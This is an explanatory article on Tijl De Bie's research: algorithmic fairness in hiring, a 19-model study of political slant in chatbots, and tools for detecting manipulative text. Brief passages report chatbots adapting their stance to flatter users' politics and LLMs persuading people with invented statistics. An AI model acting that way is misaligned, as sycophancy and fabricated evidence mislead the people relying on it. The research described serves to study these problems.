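# Tijl De Bie's public commentary in Flanders on AI, chatbots and fairness

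## Discrimination by algorithms and the limits of technical fairness, to 2023

Tijl De Bie is professor of artificial intelligence and data science at Ghent University in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. He heads the university's Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics (AIDA) group. He was previously a reader at the University of Bristol, where he listed music information retrieval, bioinformatics, text mining and media analysis among his interests. His profile on researchportal.be, the Flemish research register, now also lists recommender systems and job-market analysis. He comments publicly on chatbots and European regulation of AI.

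Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which *Is AI changing the way we speak and write?* (De Clercq, 2026) describes as computer systems trained on enormous amounts of language. In a later stage, post-training, the developer shapes how the model answers, for instance by asking people to rate its replies and adjusting it toward the ones they prefer. Both stages can introduce bias, which here means either unequal treatment of groups, as when a recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men, or political slant, as when a chatbot describes left-wing politicians more warmly than right-wing ones. De Bie worked on AI fairness, the research field that defines, measures and reduces unequal treatment by algorithms, before he examined political slant in a later study of 19 models.

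### A platform for matching people to jobs

From April 2021 to September 2022, the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, supported a Ghent project called FEAST with a grant of €150,000, according to *Fair, Effective, and Sustainable Talent Management using Conditional Network Embedding*, an entry in the EU's research database, CORDIS. The grant paid for a proof of concept, in which the team would build a prototype with public and private partners, look into the intellectual property and study the market. Employment agencies and human-resources companies already used AI to match workers to vacancies, as CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* notes. However, a system that learns from past hires also learns which people employers used to overlook. To address this, the Ghent team proposed a method called conditional network embedding (CNE), which, according to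 the project description, has "mechanisms for compensating for existing biases in the job market". The description states an aim from a funding proposal and doesn't measure the method's effect on actual job applications.

CNE treats its data as a network, in which job seekers and vacancies can be the nodes. It assigns each node a position in a mathematical space, called an embedding, so that linked nodes lie close together. It uses these positions to estimate how likely a missing link is, and a likely link between a person and a vacancy can become a recommendation. CNE also uses a prior, a set of expectations about the network such as how many links each node has, so the embedding does not have to encode information the prior already includes.

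In *DeBayes* (2020), Maarten Buyl, also at Ghent, and De Bie used this separation between prior and embedding to make predictions fairer. They first put as much information as they could about the sensitive attribute, such as gender, into the prior, including whether a node linked mostly to women. This left little information about gender for the embedding to encode. To predict new links, they replaced this prior with one that left gender out. They illustrated the idea with a network of blogs on American politics. Ordinary CNE placed liberal and conservative blogs in separate clusters, because like-minded blogs link to each other more often. When the prior included political leaning, the clusters disappeared. In their experiments, the resulting predictions were fairer than those of competing methods, while accuracy stayed high.

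Deleting gender from the data is simpler but seldom works, because other features tend to reveal it. DeBayes gets around this problem, but it needs data on everyone's gender during training in order to remove gender afterwards, and it removes a bias only to the extent that someone has written that bias into the prior. The same researchers raised both conditions as objections in their later work.

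A related project, *A network embedding approach to a fair, efficient and fulfilling job market* (researchportal.be), applied CNE to job seekers and vacancies until December 2023. De Bie also co-wrote *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems* (Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues, 2022).

### Two definitions and a constructed example

In *DeBayes*, Buyl and De Bie used several measures to judge whether predictions were fairer. Demographic parity requires that a system select every group at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires that it select qualified people at the same rate in every group. For networks, they measured the departure from parity as the largest gap in average predicted link probability between any two pairings of groups, such as men with men and men with women. For equal opportunity, they measured the same gap but counted only links that really exist. They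 also noted the drawback that even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity when groups truly differ in how often they link.

A hypothetical example shows the conflict in hiring. Two groups have 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified in the first group and 20 in the second. An employer has 70 jobs to fill and can tell exactly who is qualified.

| Selection | Selected, first / second group | Share of the qualified selected | Qualified but rejected | Unqualified but admitted |
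|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the qualified | 50 / 20 | 100% / 100% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 35 from each, qualified people first | 35 / 35 | 70% / 100% | 15 / 0 | 0 / 15 |
| 35 from each, 70% of the qualified in each | 35 / 35 | 70% / 70% | 15 / 6 | 0 / 21 |

Selecting all the qualified applicants and no one else gives equal opportunity but not demographic parity, because half of the first group is selected and only a fifth of the second. Selecting 35 people from each group restores parity, but it rejects 15 qualified people in the first group and admits 15 unqualified people in the second, so equal opportunity is lost. The selection in the last row satisfies both rules, but only because the employer rejects six qualified people in the second group and hires unqualified people from that group instead.

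### Eight limits

Moens (2024), in *AI in werving en selectie*, lists among the big claims for AI in recruitment the promise that it will eliminate human prejudice and so end discrimination. De Bie's most developed case against such promises is *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (Buyl and De Bie, 2022), a survey of the field's critics. Buyl and De Bie examined the standard approach, which is to express fairness as a mathematical constraint and impose it on the system while losing as little accuracy as possible. They found eight limits, which they called inherent because AI research cannot remove them on its own.

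To show that an algorithm makes more errors about one group, a researcher needs to know the correct answers, called the ground truth, and the data seldom contain them. A system meant to predict crime, for example, learns from arrests, and police arrest more members of a group they patrol more heavily, whatever the true rate of offending. The same problem affects COMPAS, software that estimates whether an American defendant will reoffend. Critics found that it wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, but Buyl and De Bie point out that nobody can measure those error rates properly without unbiased records. The constructed example above avoids the problem by specifying who is qualified.

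Treating similar individuals similarly requires an unbiased test of similarity, and anyone who had such a test could use it to make the decisions directly. Researchers therefore compare group averages, which can mislead. In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within most departments, the gap vanished or favoured women, who had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Averages can also hide a disadvantaged subgroup. In Buyl and De Bie's toy case, men and women do equally well on average, as do lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people, but darker-skinned women do worse than darker-skinned men. Checking every combination of traits soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 subgroups, most of them too small for statistics. Many people also do not fit fixed categories.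 Disability takes many forms, and how people report their ethnicity varies with time and place.

Nearly all fairness methods need sensitive data about who belongs to which group. People hesitate to disclose this, often because they doubt it will help them, and disclosing sexual orientation can expose them to harm. "Inherent" seems too strong a word for this limit, since lawmakers can loosen it, although legal permission to use the data would not reduce people's distrust. Buyl and De Bie cite a provision in the draft AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, that would allow developers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Wuidar, Engels and colleagues note in *Aanwerving en selectie in het tijdperk van AI* that recruitment tools fall into that category.

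A 2018 survey listed 20 definitions of fairness for yes-or-no decisions alone, some of which exclude each other. Equalised odds, for example, is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires that qualified people have the same chance *t* of selection in every group and that unqualified people also have the same chance *f* in every group. In the constructed example, the first group's selection rate is then 0.5*t* + 0.5*f* and the second group's is 0.2*t* + 0.8*f*. These rates match only if *t* equals *f*, which means that being qualified makes no difference. A similar conflict arose over COMPAS. Its defenders answered the critics by showing that black and white defendants with the same risk score reoffended at similar rates. Both sides' figures were correct, and later proofs established that, outside trivial cases, no score can satisfy both sides' criteria when the groups' underlying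 rates differ. Asking the public does not settle the matter either, because people tend to judge a procedure by whether it favoured them.

Developers can test only for biases they have thought of. Buyl and De Bie quote a technology worker from an earlier interview study: "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". Some biases appear only after a system is released, when the people it is used on no longer resemble those in its training data. Buyl and De Bie therefore welcomed the draft AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems keep monitoring them on the market.

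Each fair system depends on assumptions and compromises specific to its setting, so one designed for university admissions cannot be used for lending without changes. Software toolkits such as AIF360 and Fairlearn offer ready-made measurements and corrections, but practitioners found them hard to adapt to their own systems.

A fair score does not guarantee a fair outcome, because in high-stakes settings a person usually has the last word. In one experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed participants an algorithm's risk assessments of defendants. On average, the participants rated black defendants as riskier than the algorithm had, and white defendants as less risky. In recruitment, unfairness can also enter before applicants are scored. According to news.belgium.be's *AI & rekrutering in België* (2026), 74% of recruiters in Belgium use AI in at least one phase of selection, mainly to write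 vacancies, draft interview questions and search for candidates. If the wording of a vacancy discourages women from applying, a constraint on how applicants are scored does not help them.

Each choice described so far gives whoever makes it power that can be abused. A company can pick the definition of fairness that suits its business, or group people in a way that hides those it disadvantages. It can also use the need for sensitive data to justify more surveillance, which would probably fall mostly on people who are already disadvantaged.

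The eight limitations are not equally serious. Proofs show that definitions of fairness can conflict, and a missing ground truth undermines almost any measurement that depends on it. The problems with toolkits were observed in particular products, and better ones might reduce them.

### How fairness researchers can answer

The best answers to this paper address its general argument without naming it. One is that the impossibility proofs demand exact equality, while a practitioner may be content with a small gap. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a map of the limits of fair algorithms, cites Buyl and De Bie and also lists a 2023 conference paper, *The possibility of fairness*, which revisits the proofs under practical conditions. Under equalised odds, the gap in selection rates equals the difference between the groups' shares of qualified people, multiplied by *t* minus *f*, the difference between qualified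 and unqualified applicants' chances of being chosen. If 25% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified, a perfect selector comes within five percentage points of parity. With the 50% and 20% of the constructed example, keeping the gap to five points means qualified applicants can be at most 17 points more likely to be chosen than unqualified ones. The reply therefore works for modest differences between groups but not for large ones, where accusations of discrimination tend to be loudest.

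A stronger reply is that human recruiters also lack a ground truth and a universal definition of fairness, and their hunches leave much less to audit. Buyl and De Bie grant most of this. They write that many of their limits belong to fairness as an ethical value and not to AI alone. Large datasets let researchers detect bias with a statistical power they lacked before, and if developers could properly correct an AI system, society might even prefer it to human decision-makers. They conclude that technical fairness is no panacea but remains a valuable tool within broader solutions. On this reading, the eight limits are reasons not to trust a certificate of fairness, but they are little help in deciding whether a person or a machine should read the applications. The reply is weakest on the limit of abuse, because a number that looks objective can shield a bad decision better than a recruiter's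 opinion can.

Lawyers have reached a similar middle position. The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, called fairness methods a positive development in its *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), but asked whether they are enough to test for discrimination in the legal sense. The study it commissioned, Weerts's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), found that the methods share features with the frameworks used in legal assessment.

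### De Bie's public remarks on discrimination

Searches of the public broadcaster VRT and the newspapers De Standaard and De Tijd found no article by De Bie or quoting him, so this account of his public views relies on a university essay, an interview and lecture slides. None of the three is mainly about hiring discrimination. The interview, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), was for the psychology news site PsyPost and covers political slant. *The Future of AI* (De Bie, 2025), the slides from a lecture on 4 December 2025, covers job matching, showing a matching system from 2023 beside a voice-based AI career coach from 2025. The slides list "unintended harm" among the challenges for AI without mentioning discrimination.

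In *Who decides what AI is allowed to say?*, an essay for a Ghent University event on 4 March 2026, De Bie (2026) wrote that undesirable biases from training data can "in principle, be surgically removed", and invited readers to try that with a human being. He was discussing the supposed neutrality of chatbots, and then asked whether companies do remove such biases. Applied to unequal treatment, the remark sounds more confident than the 2022 survey, though the two are compatible. *DeBayes* is a method for this kind of removal, and it works once someone has identified the bias, obtained the sensitive data and chosen a definition of fairness. The survey explains why those conditions are so often not met in practice.

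## The study of political leanings in chatbots, 2024 to 2026

Researchers can measure how far a system departs from a chosen definition of fairness. Political slant is harder to measure because people disagree about what an unslanted answer would look like. In October 2024, De Bie and nine other researchers from Ghent University and the Public University of Navarre in Spain avoided this problem by comparing chatbots with each other instead of with a neutral standard. For their paper, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers et al., 2024), they asked LLMs to describe thousands of well-known people and recorded how favourable each description was. In this research, a model's ideological stance is the pattern in how favourably it describes political figures with different views.

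Earlier studies mostly gave chatbots political questionnaires. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) gave 11 such tests to 24 chatbots, and most tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. However, a chatbot's answer to a multiple-choice question can change with the wording or the order of the options, and people rarely ask chatbots such questions. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) made a similar criticism. Developers had also made direct questions less informative. According to Telecinco's *ChatGPT 'muestra' su ideología cuando se le pregunta por personajes controvertidos* (2024), OpenAI began to limit ChatGPT's answers about its own opinions after many users asked for them, and other companies did the same. The words a chatbot uses to describe a politician can still convey a judgement.

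### Two preprints and a journal article

The first version covered 17 models, two languages (English and Chinese) and 4,339 people. In January 2025, Buyl and colleagues replaced it with a study of 19 models in the six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The number of people fell to 3,991 because each now needed a Wikipedia summary in all six languages. The team dropped older models such as GPT-3.5 and added new ones, including Elon Musk's Grok, the Chinese model DeepSeek and three Russian models.

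*npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), on 7 January 2026. The researchers kept the data of the second preprint but described its weaknesses more fully. They had queried all the models between 11 November and 12 December 2024, so even the newest were more than a year old when the article appeared.

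### Edward Snowden in two stages

The team selected people from Pantheon, a database of about 89,000 famous people, who were born after 1850 and did not die before 1920. It included every activist, diplomat and political scientist who met these basic conditions. Politicians and soldiers also had to pass a threshold for popularity on Wikipedia, and people in less political occupations had to pass a higher one. The study's "political persons" include the Belgian footballer Romelu Lukaku. On the final list, 1,087 people, more than a quarter, came from occupations the team considered the least controversial.

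The article illustrates the procedure with Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American mass surveillance in 2013. In the first stage, the researchers gave Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, only the instruction "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Claude summarised his career, the leaks, his flight to Russia and the effects of his disclosures, and noted that some people consider him a hero and others a traitor. In the second stage, the researchers pasted this text into a new conversation, told Claude that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. In trials, models had refused less often when the text seemed to come from somebody else. Claude had to choose from five options ranging from "very negative" to "very positive", and it chose "neutral".

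The researchers then turned the five options into numbers from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25. Claude's "neutral" became 0.5. When asked about its own text on Snowden, Jais, a model from the United Arab Emirates, had answered that the writer "likely thinks very positively" of him, an answer that became 1.

The team linked people to political views using 61 tags adapted from the Manifesto Project, which codes the topics in party manifestos. They used GPT-4 to assign tags to each person based on the person's English Wikipedia summary. Snowden received eight, including support for human rights, support for democracy, criticism of the United States and support for Russia. His 0.5 therefore counted toward Claude's average for each of those tags. A model's 61 averages in one language make up its stance in that language.

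The researchers collected 307,307 pairs of descriptions and ratings from 77 combinations of model and language. They discarded about 16% of the pairs, mostly because the model refused to describe the person or described someone else.

Some models give higher marks than others, so the team looked at relative differences. If one model rated people in general 0.05 higher than its competitors did, and people with the equality tag 0.12 higher, only the extra 0.07 would suggest a preference for equality.

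### Differences by region, language and company

In a statistical summary of the 77 stances, a single axis accounts for 54.7% of the variation between them. The authors interpret this axis as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. A second axis, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order, accounts for another 11.3%. These percentages show how much of the variation falls along each axis, but not how large the variation is overall.

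The researchers then averaged the ratings in two ways, by the region where a company had built the model and by the language of the prompt. The table gives the most distinctive results, relative to the other groups.

| Region | Models built there | Models prompted in its main languages |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | More favourable to people tagged with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups | Same tags, plus environmentalism and support for the EU |
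| China | Especially critical of China's opponents | More favourable to China's supporters, very negative about its opponents |
| Russia | More favourable to people tagged with Russia or the USSR, nationalisation and Marxism | More favourable to people tagged with Russia or the USSR, nationalisation and centralisation, and more critical of the West |
| Arab countries | Less favourable to people tagged with human rights, equality, peace and minority groups | More favourable to people tagged with technology and the free market |

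The contrast was clearest between American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher. The Chinese models' ratings were highest, relative to the American models', for Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Some differences do not fit a political explanation. In the first version of the study, the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri and the East German security chief Erich Mielke scored higher in English than in Chinese, and the researchers could not explain the gap they found for Princess Mafalda of Savoy.

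Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than other American models to people associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Meta's models resembled Gemini, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's resembled Grok. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was relatively favourable to the United States and Europe, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was relatively favourable to China and Russia.

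In the first version, too, OpenAI's models rated critics of the EU and the welfare state relatively highly, and rated people tagged with equality and human rights lower than other Western models did. This doesn't contradict Rozado's findings or ChatGPT's reputation as left-leaning, because a model can be left of centre on a questionnaire and still be more conservative than Gemini.

### De Bie's reading and Musk's post

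In the PsyPost interview of 26 February 2026, De Bie told Dolan that companies try to calm worries about their influence on public debate by calling their models neutral. He objected that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", since people from different cultures and backgrounds disagree about what is neutral on a particular issue. In his view, choosing an LLM therefore also means choosing "a particular ideological lens".

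He also said that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", but that their impact could be substantial because so many people will use these models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes chatbots as an increasingly important source of public information. The study did not measure whether slanted descriptions change readers' minds or how many readers get their descriptions from the same model, and the argument from scale depends on both. If people use many models with different stances, some of the influence may cancel out. The article's main concern is countries or language areas where one or a few models dominate.

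In his essay of March 2026, De Bie uses Musk's reaction to the study to illustrate how people disagree about neutrality. He recounts that Musk shared the study on X with the caption "Imagine an all-powerful woke AI." De Bie adds that, according to Musk, Grok is therefore the most neutral model, and that others may disagree. The study supports neither side because it doesn't define a neutral point, and its first version did not include Grok.

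### Does a model's rating of its own text measure ideology?

A person who asks a chatbot about Snowden sees only the description, but the study's score also depends on how the model then rates that description. Two models that show users identical text about him would score 0.25 apart if one rated the text "neutral" and the other "positive". The researchers acknowledge that the score combines both steps. They decided against using a single judge for all the texts because its ideology would have biased every result, and against having every model judge every text because that would have cost too much and complicated the analysis.

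The team could have run a smaller check on the 200 people it had already used to try out its prompts. Having each of the 19 models rate all 19 models' English descriptions of those people would have taken 72,200 ratings, less than a quarter of the number the study collected. The results would have shown how much of the difference between Gemini and Grok comes from what they write and how much from how they grade it.

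The tags are a second weak point. Snowden probably received the tag for supporting Russia because his Wikipedia summary mentions his Russian citizenship. If so, a model that praises him for defending privacy also gets a slightly higher average for pro-Russian figures. One such case hardly matters among 3,991 people, but nobody knows how common they are, because the team only spot-checked GPT-4's tags and did not systematically compare them with human judgements. In the preprints, the team wrote that tagging errors would only make their results less statistically significant. In the journal article, they wrote instead that errors do not reduce significance, because the same tags are used for every model, but that bias in the tagging affects which patterns they can find. The second account is more candid, because a highly significant result can still be labelled wrongly.

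The scores also exclude refusals. When the researchers asked GigaChat, a model from the Russian bank Sberbank, to rate the text about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, it replied in Russian that it did not like changing the subject but that this was "one of those times". YandexGPT answered a request about Hunter Biden by pointing to a search engine. The team had to remove both responses as invalid, although they may reveal more about political slant than a "neutral" rating would. The study therefore measures slant only in valid responses, and may underestimate the differences between models that avoid different people.

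These problems make individual tag scores uncertain, but they do not easily explain the overall pattern, in which Chinese models prompted in Chinese mark down Hong Kong dissidents and American models prompted in English do not. Random errors in grading or tagging would not follow geopolitical divisions so closely.

### Did the creators cause the differences?

The study's title claims more than the study was designed to show. The researchers write that they did not aim to identify causes, since most companies disclose too little about how they build their models. They also did not measure any creator's views. De Bie was more careful when he told PsyPost that the models' viewpoints appear to align with "what are commonly perceived to be" their creators' views.

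The effect of language is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. In the first version, 14 of the 15 models tested in both languages shifted in the same direction when the researchers switched from English to Chinese. The company behind a model stays the same when the language of the question changes, so its ideology alone cannot explain the shift. The training data is a likelier source, since Chinese texts about Deng Xiaoping differ from English ones. It could also explain part of the regional pattern. YandexGPT, for example, supports only Russian and English, and Russian texts may make up more of its training data than they do for a model built for many languages.

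The differences between American models prompted in English are better evidence for the influence of companies, because language and country are the same. Even among these models, the match with their creators' views is uneven. Grok's stance fits Musk's reputation, but few people would have predicted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would resemble Grok. In the first version, the models of the French company Mistral were less favourable to supporters of the EU than other Western models. Teuken, a German-led model whose makers set out to reflect European values, fits the paper's title better, since it was at the progressive end when prompted in French and Spanish. It also gave "very negative" ratings unusually often, which makes its scores harder to interpret.

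Companies can shift a model's stance. Rozado moved models to chosen places on the political spectrum by training them further on modest amounts of political text. The models he tested before they had been adapted for conversation did not show the same leftward lean. This might suggest that the lean arises in post-training, but Rozado calls the result inconclusive because those models answered the questions so incoherently. Euronews (2025) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a left-leaning bias in reward models, which learn from human preferences and are used to score answers during post-training. A company could therefore produce a slanted model unintentionally, because of its raters' preferences. The evidence supports the claim that developers' choices matter, but it does not show that a model expresses its developers' beliefs.

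### Newer models and changing answers

The 19 models of late 2024 are now two years old, and a stance can change between versions. Euronews describes a study in which researchers at Peking University asked several ChatGPT models the same political questions more than 3,000 times each. The answers remained on the libertarian left, but those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved significantly to the right over time. The 2024 ranking of Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to the current products with those names. The Ghent team calls its results a snapshot and has published its data and code so that others can repeat the test.

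A chatbot's stance can also depend on the user. In May 2026, researchers at the Brazilian university UNICAMP published *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a paper on how chatbots adapt to their users' political leanings. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian research news service, reports that the extent of this adaptation varied considerably between systems. The behaviour may be a side effect of post-training, in which raters can reward agreement as well as accuracy. The Ghent prompts gave no information about the user, so they captured each model's default stance. If a chatbot has information from earlier conversations that its user is conservative, it may take a different stance from the one the Ghent study measured.

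### Can nobody define neutrality?

Buyl and colleagues suggest that their results support philosophers such as Michel Foucault and Antonio Gramsci, who rejected the idea of ideological neutrality. This is the weakest step in their argument, because one chatbot may be neutral even if all 19 differ. The researchers also assumed that they could not identify a neutral position, so their study cannot confirm that assumption. The support for De Bie's claim comes from the philosophical argument and the fact that people disagree.

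De Bie said in the interview that a model can present several viewpoints but "will always have to make subjective choices as to what to emphasize". His point applies even if a developer defines neutrality as even-handedness and checks, for example, whether a chatbot puts as much effort into arguing for a policy as against it. Claude's text on Snowden is an example. It mentions the espionage charge and presents the views of him as a hero and as a traitor, and Claude rated it neutral. However, the part on his impact lists debates about privacy, changes in surveillance law and new company policies but no damage to intelligence work, so a former intelligence officer would probably not call it balanced.

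This objection shows that even-handedness is only part of neutrality, but the test still has some value. In 2022, Buyl and De Bie likewise considered fairness methods useful despite the lack of a universal definition of fairness. By the same reasoning, a company could publish how its model scores on several definitions of neutrality, and users could decide which ones matter to them. The claim that neutrality "cannot even be defined" is therefore too strong. It would be safer to say that no single definition will satisfy everyone, which is enough to support De Bie's warning about ideological lenses and his doubts about laws that demand neutral AI.

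Voting advice is a harder case for De Bie. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), a news item from April of that year, reports that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini tend to favour certain parties when people ask whom to vote for. Researchers at Denmark's national centre for AI in society, who carried out the analysis, conclude that chatbots are unsuitable for advice about elections. A user can judge such advice without a theory of neutrality, by comparing the recommended party's programme with the views they gave the chatbot. He would point out that summarising a programme still involves choosing what to emphasise, but a chatbot that keeps recommending parties voters disagree with is giving bad advice by any definition.

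## Persuasion, safety and the limits of AI, 2024 to 2025

A chatbot's slant matters mainly if it changes what readers believe, which the comparison of 19 models did not test. De Bie's current ERC project, VIGILIA, deals with how texts influence their readers. CORDIS's *Battling cognitive biases in the post-truth era* gives the project's hypothesis that society is approaching a point where hardly anyone can tell fact from fiction "in all but the most trivial questions".

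People process information with mental shortcuts, which usually work but also cause predictable errors called cognitive biases. Most people, for instance, find a claim more believable after hearing it several times. Such errors spread because people rely on each other to form opinions. Generative AI could make this worse by producing convincing falsehoods on a scale that no human propagandist could match. According to the project description, combining it with virtual reality could bring "a post-truth era on steroids". The phrase is typical of a funding proposal, and the description contains no evidence that such an era is near.

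The team's remedy is software it calls virtual guardian angels, or VIGILs, for news readers, journalists, scientists and politicians. These tools would look for triggers, which are features of a text that set off a bias in the reader. The team also plans to study how biases affect trust between people and polarisation in society. Two papers from 2026 report on the first step, finding the triggers.

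### A guardian angel in the browser

*Vigil* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) presents a free Chrome extension designed mainly for X and news sites. As the user scrolls, the extension tracks the post or paragraph on the screen. When the user clicks "Analyze", an LLM looks for triggers in that text. The extension underlines each one and explains which bias it may exploit. The user can then ask the LLM to rewrite the text more neutrally, hide the post, or restore the original with one click.

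The extension looks for 14 types of trigger, which Kang and colleagues took from a list of propaganda techniques used in a 2020 research competition. They matched each technique to a bias, for example pairing appeals to authority with authority bias. They then tested the software on 75 news articles in which human annotators had already marked the techniques. About 63% of the techniques it reported for an article were among those the annotators had found there. Combined with the overall score, this implies that it found slightly less than half of what the annotators had marked. The team prioritised avoiding false alarms, arguing that they damage users' trust more than missed triggers do.

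Users who do not want to send what they read to a company can run a small LLM inside the browser. On a recent laptop this took a median of 3.4 seconds per text, compared with 3.9 seconds for a cloud service. But the accuracy test used GPT-4o, a much larger cloud model, so nobody knows how many triggers the private version finds. The rewriting is also untested. Kang and colleagues say the new text means the same as the old, but leave a way of checking this to future work.

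### Finding the passages that mislead

Propaganda techniques are only a stand-in for cognitive biases, so the group built its own test. For *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained annotators marked nine kinds of bias trigger in 50 English news articles, and Fettach settled their disagreements. The annotators could not go by wording alone. According to their codebook, a nutrition expert who warns that a new infant formula is "potentially devastating" triggers authority bias if the expert's title takes the place of evidence, but the same expert reporting a study's results does not.

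Six LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, then did the same job. The table compares their results after they had seen ten annotated articles with the agreement between the two annotators. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and misses lower it.

| Task | Six LLMs | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Name the triggers in an article (F1) | 0.64 to 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Name exactly the right set of triggers | 5% to 13% of articles | 36% of articles |
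| Find the passages that form each trigger (F1) | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.50 |

Fettach and De Bie conclude that the models approach human agreement on the first task. This is less impressive than it sounds because a few triggers are very common. Repetition of a claim, for example, occurs in 45 of the 50 articles. The published counts imply that a program that assigned the four most common triggers to every article, without reading any of them, would score 0.59. Four of the six models scored lower than that when given no examples. The program does depend on information about which triggers are common, but ten annotated articles can give a model much the same information.

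The models' mistakes on the third task suggest that they respond to manipulative-sounding words without checking whether the article supports its claims. In one article without any triggers, all six labelled a sentence citing a public health agency for a fact as authority bias, and a plain report of a death toll as negativity bias. In most of the passages the models marked for authority bias, negativity bias and declinism (idealising the past), neither annotator had marked any bias. Of the passages wrongly marked for negativity bias, 59% contained a negative word, compared with 20% of random passages of the same length.

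The models may do better with more help, since they got only one line per bias while the annotators worked from a detailed codebook. For now, the result is awkward for a browser extension whose main feature is underlining the exact words that mislead.

### What makes LLMs persuasive

Whether readers need such protection depends on how persuasive LLMs are. De Bie and three co-authors reviewed experiments on this question in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), and have since extended the review to October 2025. They find that LLMs have often persuaded people as well as human writers do, and sometimes better. In an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 44% of those who read an article by GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, and 47% of those who read real propaganda. LLMs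 can also weaken false beliefs. When Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 discuss conspiracy theories with people who believed in them, the participants' belief fell by about a fifth, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Experiments probably overstate the persuasive effect outside the laboratory, where people are not paid to read a message to the end. Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots are as persuasive per person as human-made video advertisements, but that the cost of getting voters to talk to a chatbot limits their use. Doudkin and colleagues tried to promote greener habits with either a fixed text or a chatbot conversation, and found no significant change in self-reported behaviour after either.

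The evidence on personalised messages is mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts found that political messages tailored with up to nine facts about the reader worked no better than a good general one. But in live debates run by Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 was more persuasive when it was given basic facts about its opponent. Noels and colleagues suspect that the negative results show how little researchers know about tailoring messages well. They reason that a personalised approach has more options than a general one. This means the best tailored message cannot be worse than the best general one, but the difference could be tiny.

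The review also includes findings that pose a problem for VIGILIA. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasive strategies and found that telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to what other people think. Lin and colleagues found that an LLM lost more than half of its persuasive effect when they told it to avoid facts and evidence. If LLMs persuade mainly by citing evidence, a tool that looks for rhetorical triggers will miss much of their influence.

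The evidence may also be false. Timm and colleagues instructed LLMs to invent plausible statistics, and in personalised debates these models changed people's minds more often than ordinary human arguments did. In the BAIT codebook, the acceptable version of the nutrition expert's statement cites a study in *The Lancet*, 4,200 participants and a 12% increase in harm. A chatbot could make up all those details and the passage would still contain no trigger. Kang and colleagues leave the accuracy of a text to other tools. This is reasonable, but it means their extension does not address convincing falsehoods, which VIGILIA's own description includes a warning about.

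### Who decides what is manipulative?

Flagging manipulation also requires value judgements. To find negativity bias, an annotator must decide whether a text gives bad news more weight than the facts justify. One of the two annotators found it in 24 articles and the other in 11. The codebook lists "the science is settled" as a possible sign of authority bias, although many climate scientists would call that a fair summary of their field. It has a category for texts that idealise the past, but none for texts that make the past look worse than it was. The tool is therefore more likely to flag a politician who promises to restore something lost than one who promises to leave a dark age behind. Fettach and De Bie did not compare how often left-wing and right-wing texts contain triggers.

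De Bie does not answer this objection directly in either paper. CORDIS records a promise to treat ethical issues as "first-class questions". The closest thing to an answer is a passage headed "No censorship", in which Kang and colleagues write that the extension never removes content on its own initiative and that users can undo every change. They also note that its code is open and that its categories come from published research. These points answer a charge of censorship well, but they are weaker against the charge of hidden value judgements, since the researchers who drew up the published categories had to make such judgements too.

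The extension also has an automatic mode, which users have to switch on. It covers each new post while the LLM works, then shows a rewritten version or hides the post. The user can bring back the original, but reads the LLM's version first. De Bie says that neutrality cannot be defined and that every LLM has an ideological lens, so an LLM that "neutralizes" a political post would probably add its own slant.

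The best defence is that most triggers concern a text's rhetorical methods rather than its conclusions. Repetition, for example, is a trigger whichever party uses it. Users can also choose the LLM, and other developers can add detectors based on different values. This defence works well for underlining, because the reader sees the original words next to the explanation and can disagree, but it is much weaker for automatic rewriting.

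### The lecture of December 2025

There are no press remarks from De Bie on AI's abilities and dangers more broadly, so the best record of what he covers is the slides from *The Future of AI*, his lecture for SAI, a Belgian association for IT professionals. The slides are mostly headings, so they show his topics and some of his opinions but few of his arguments.

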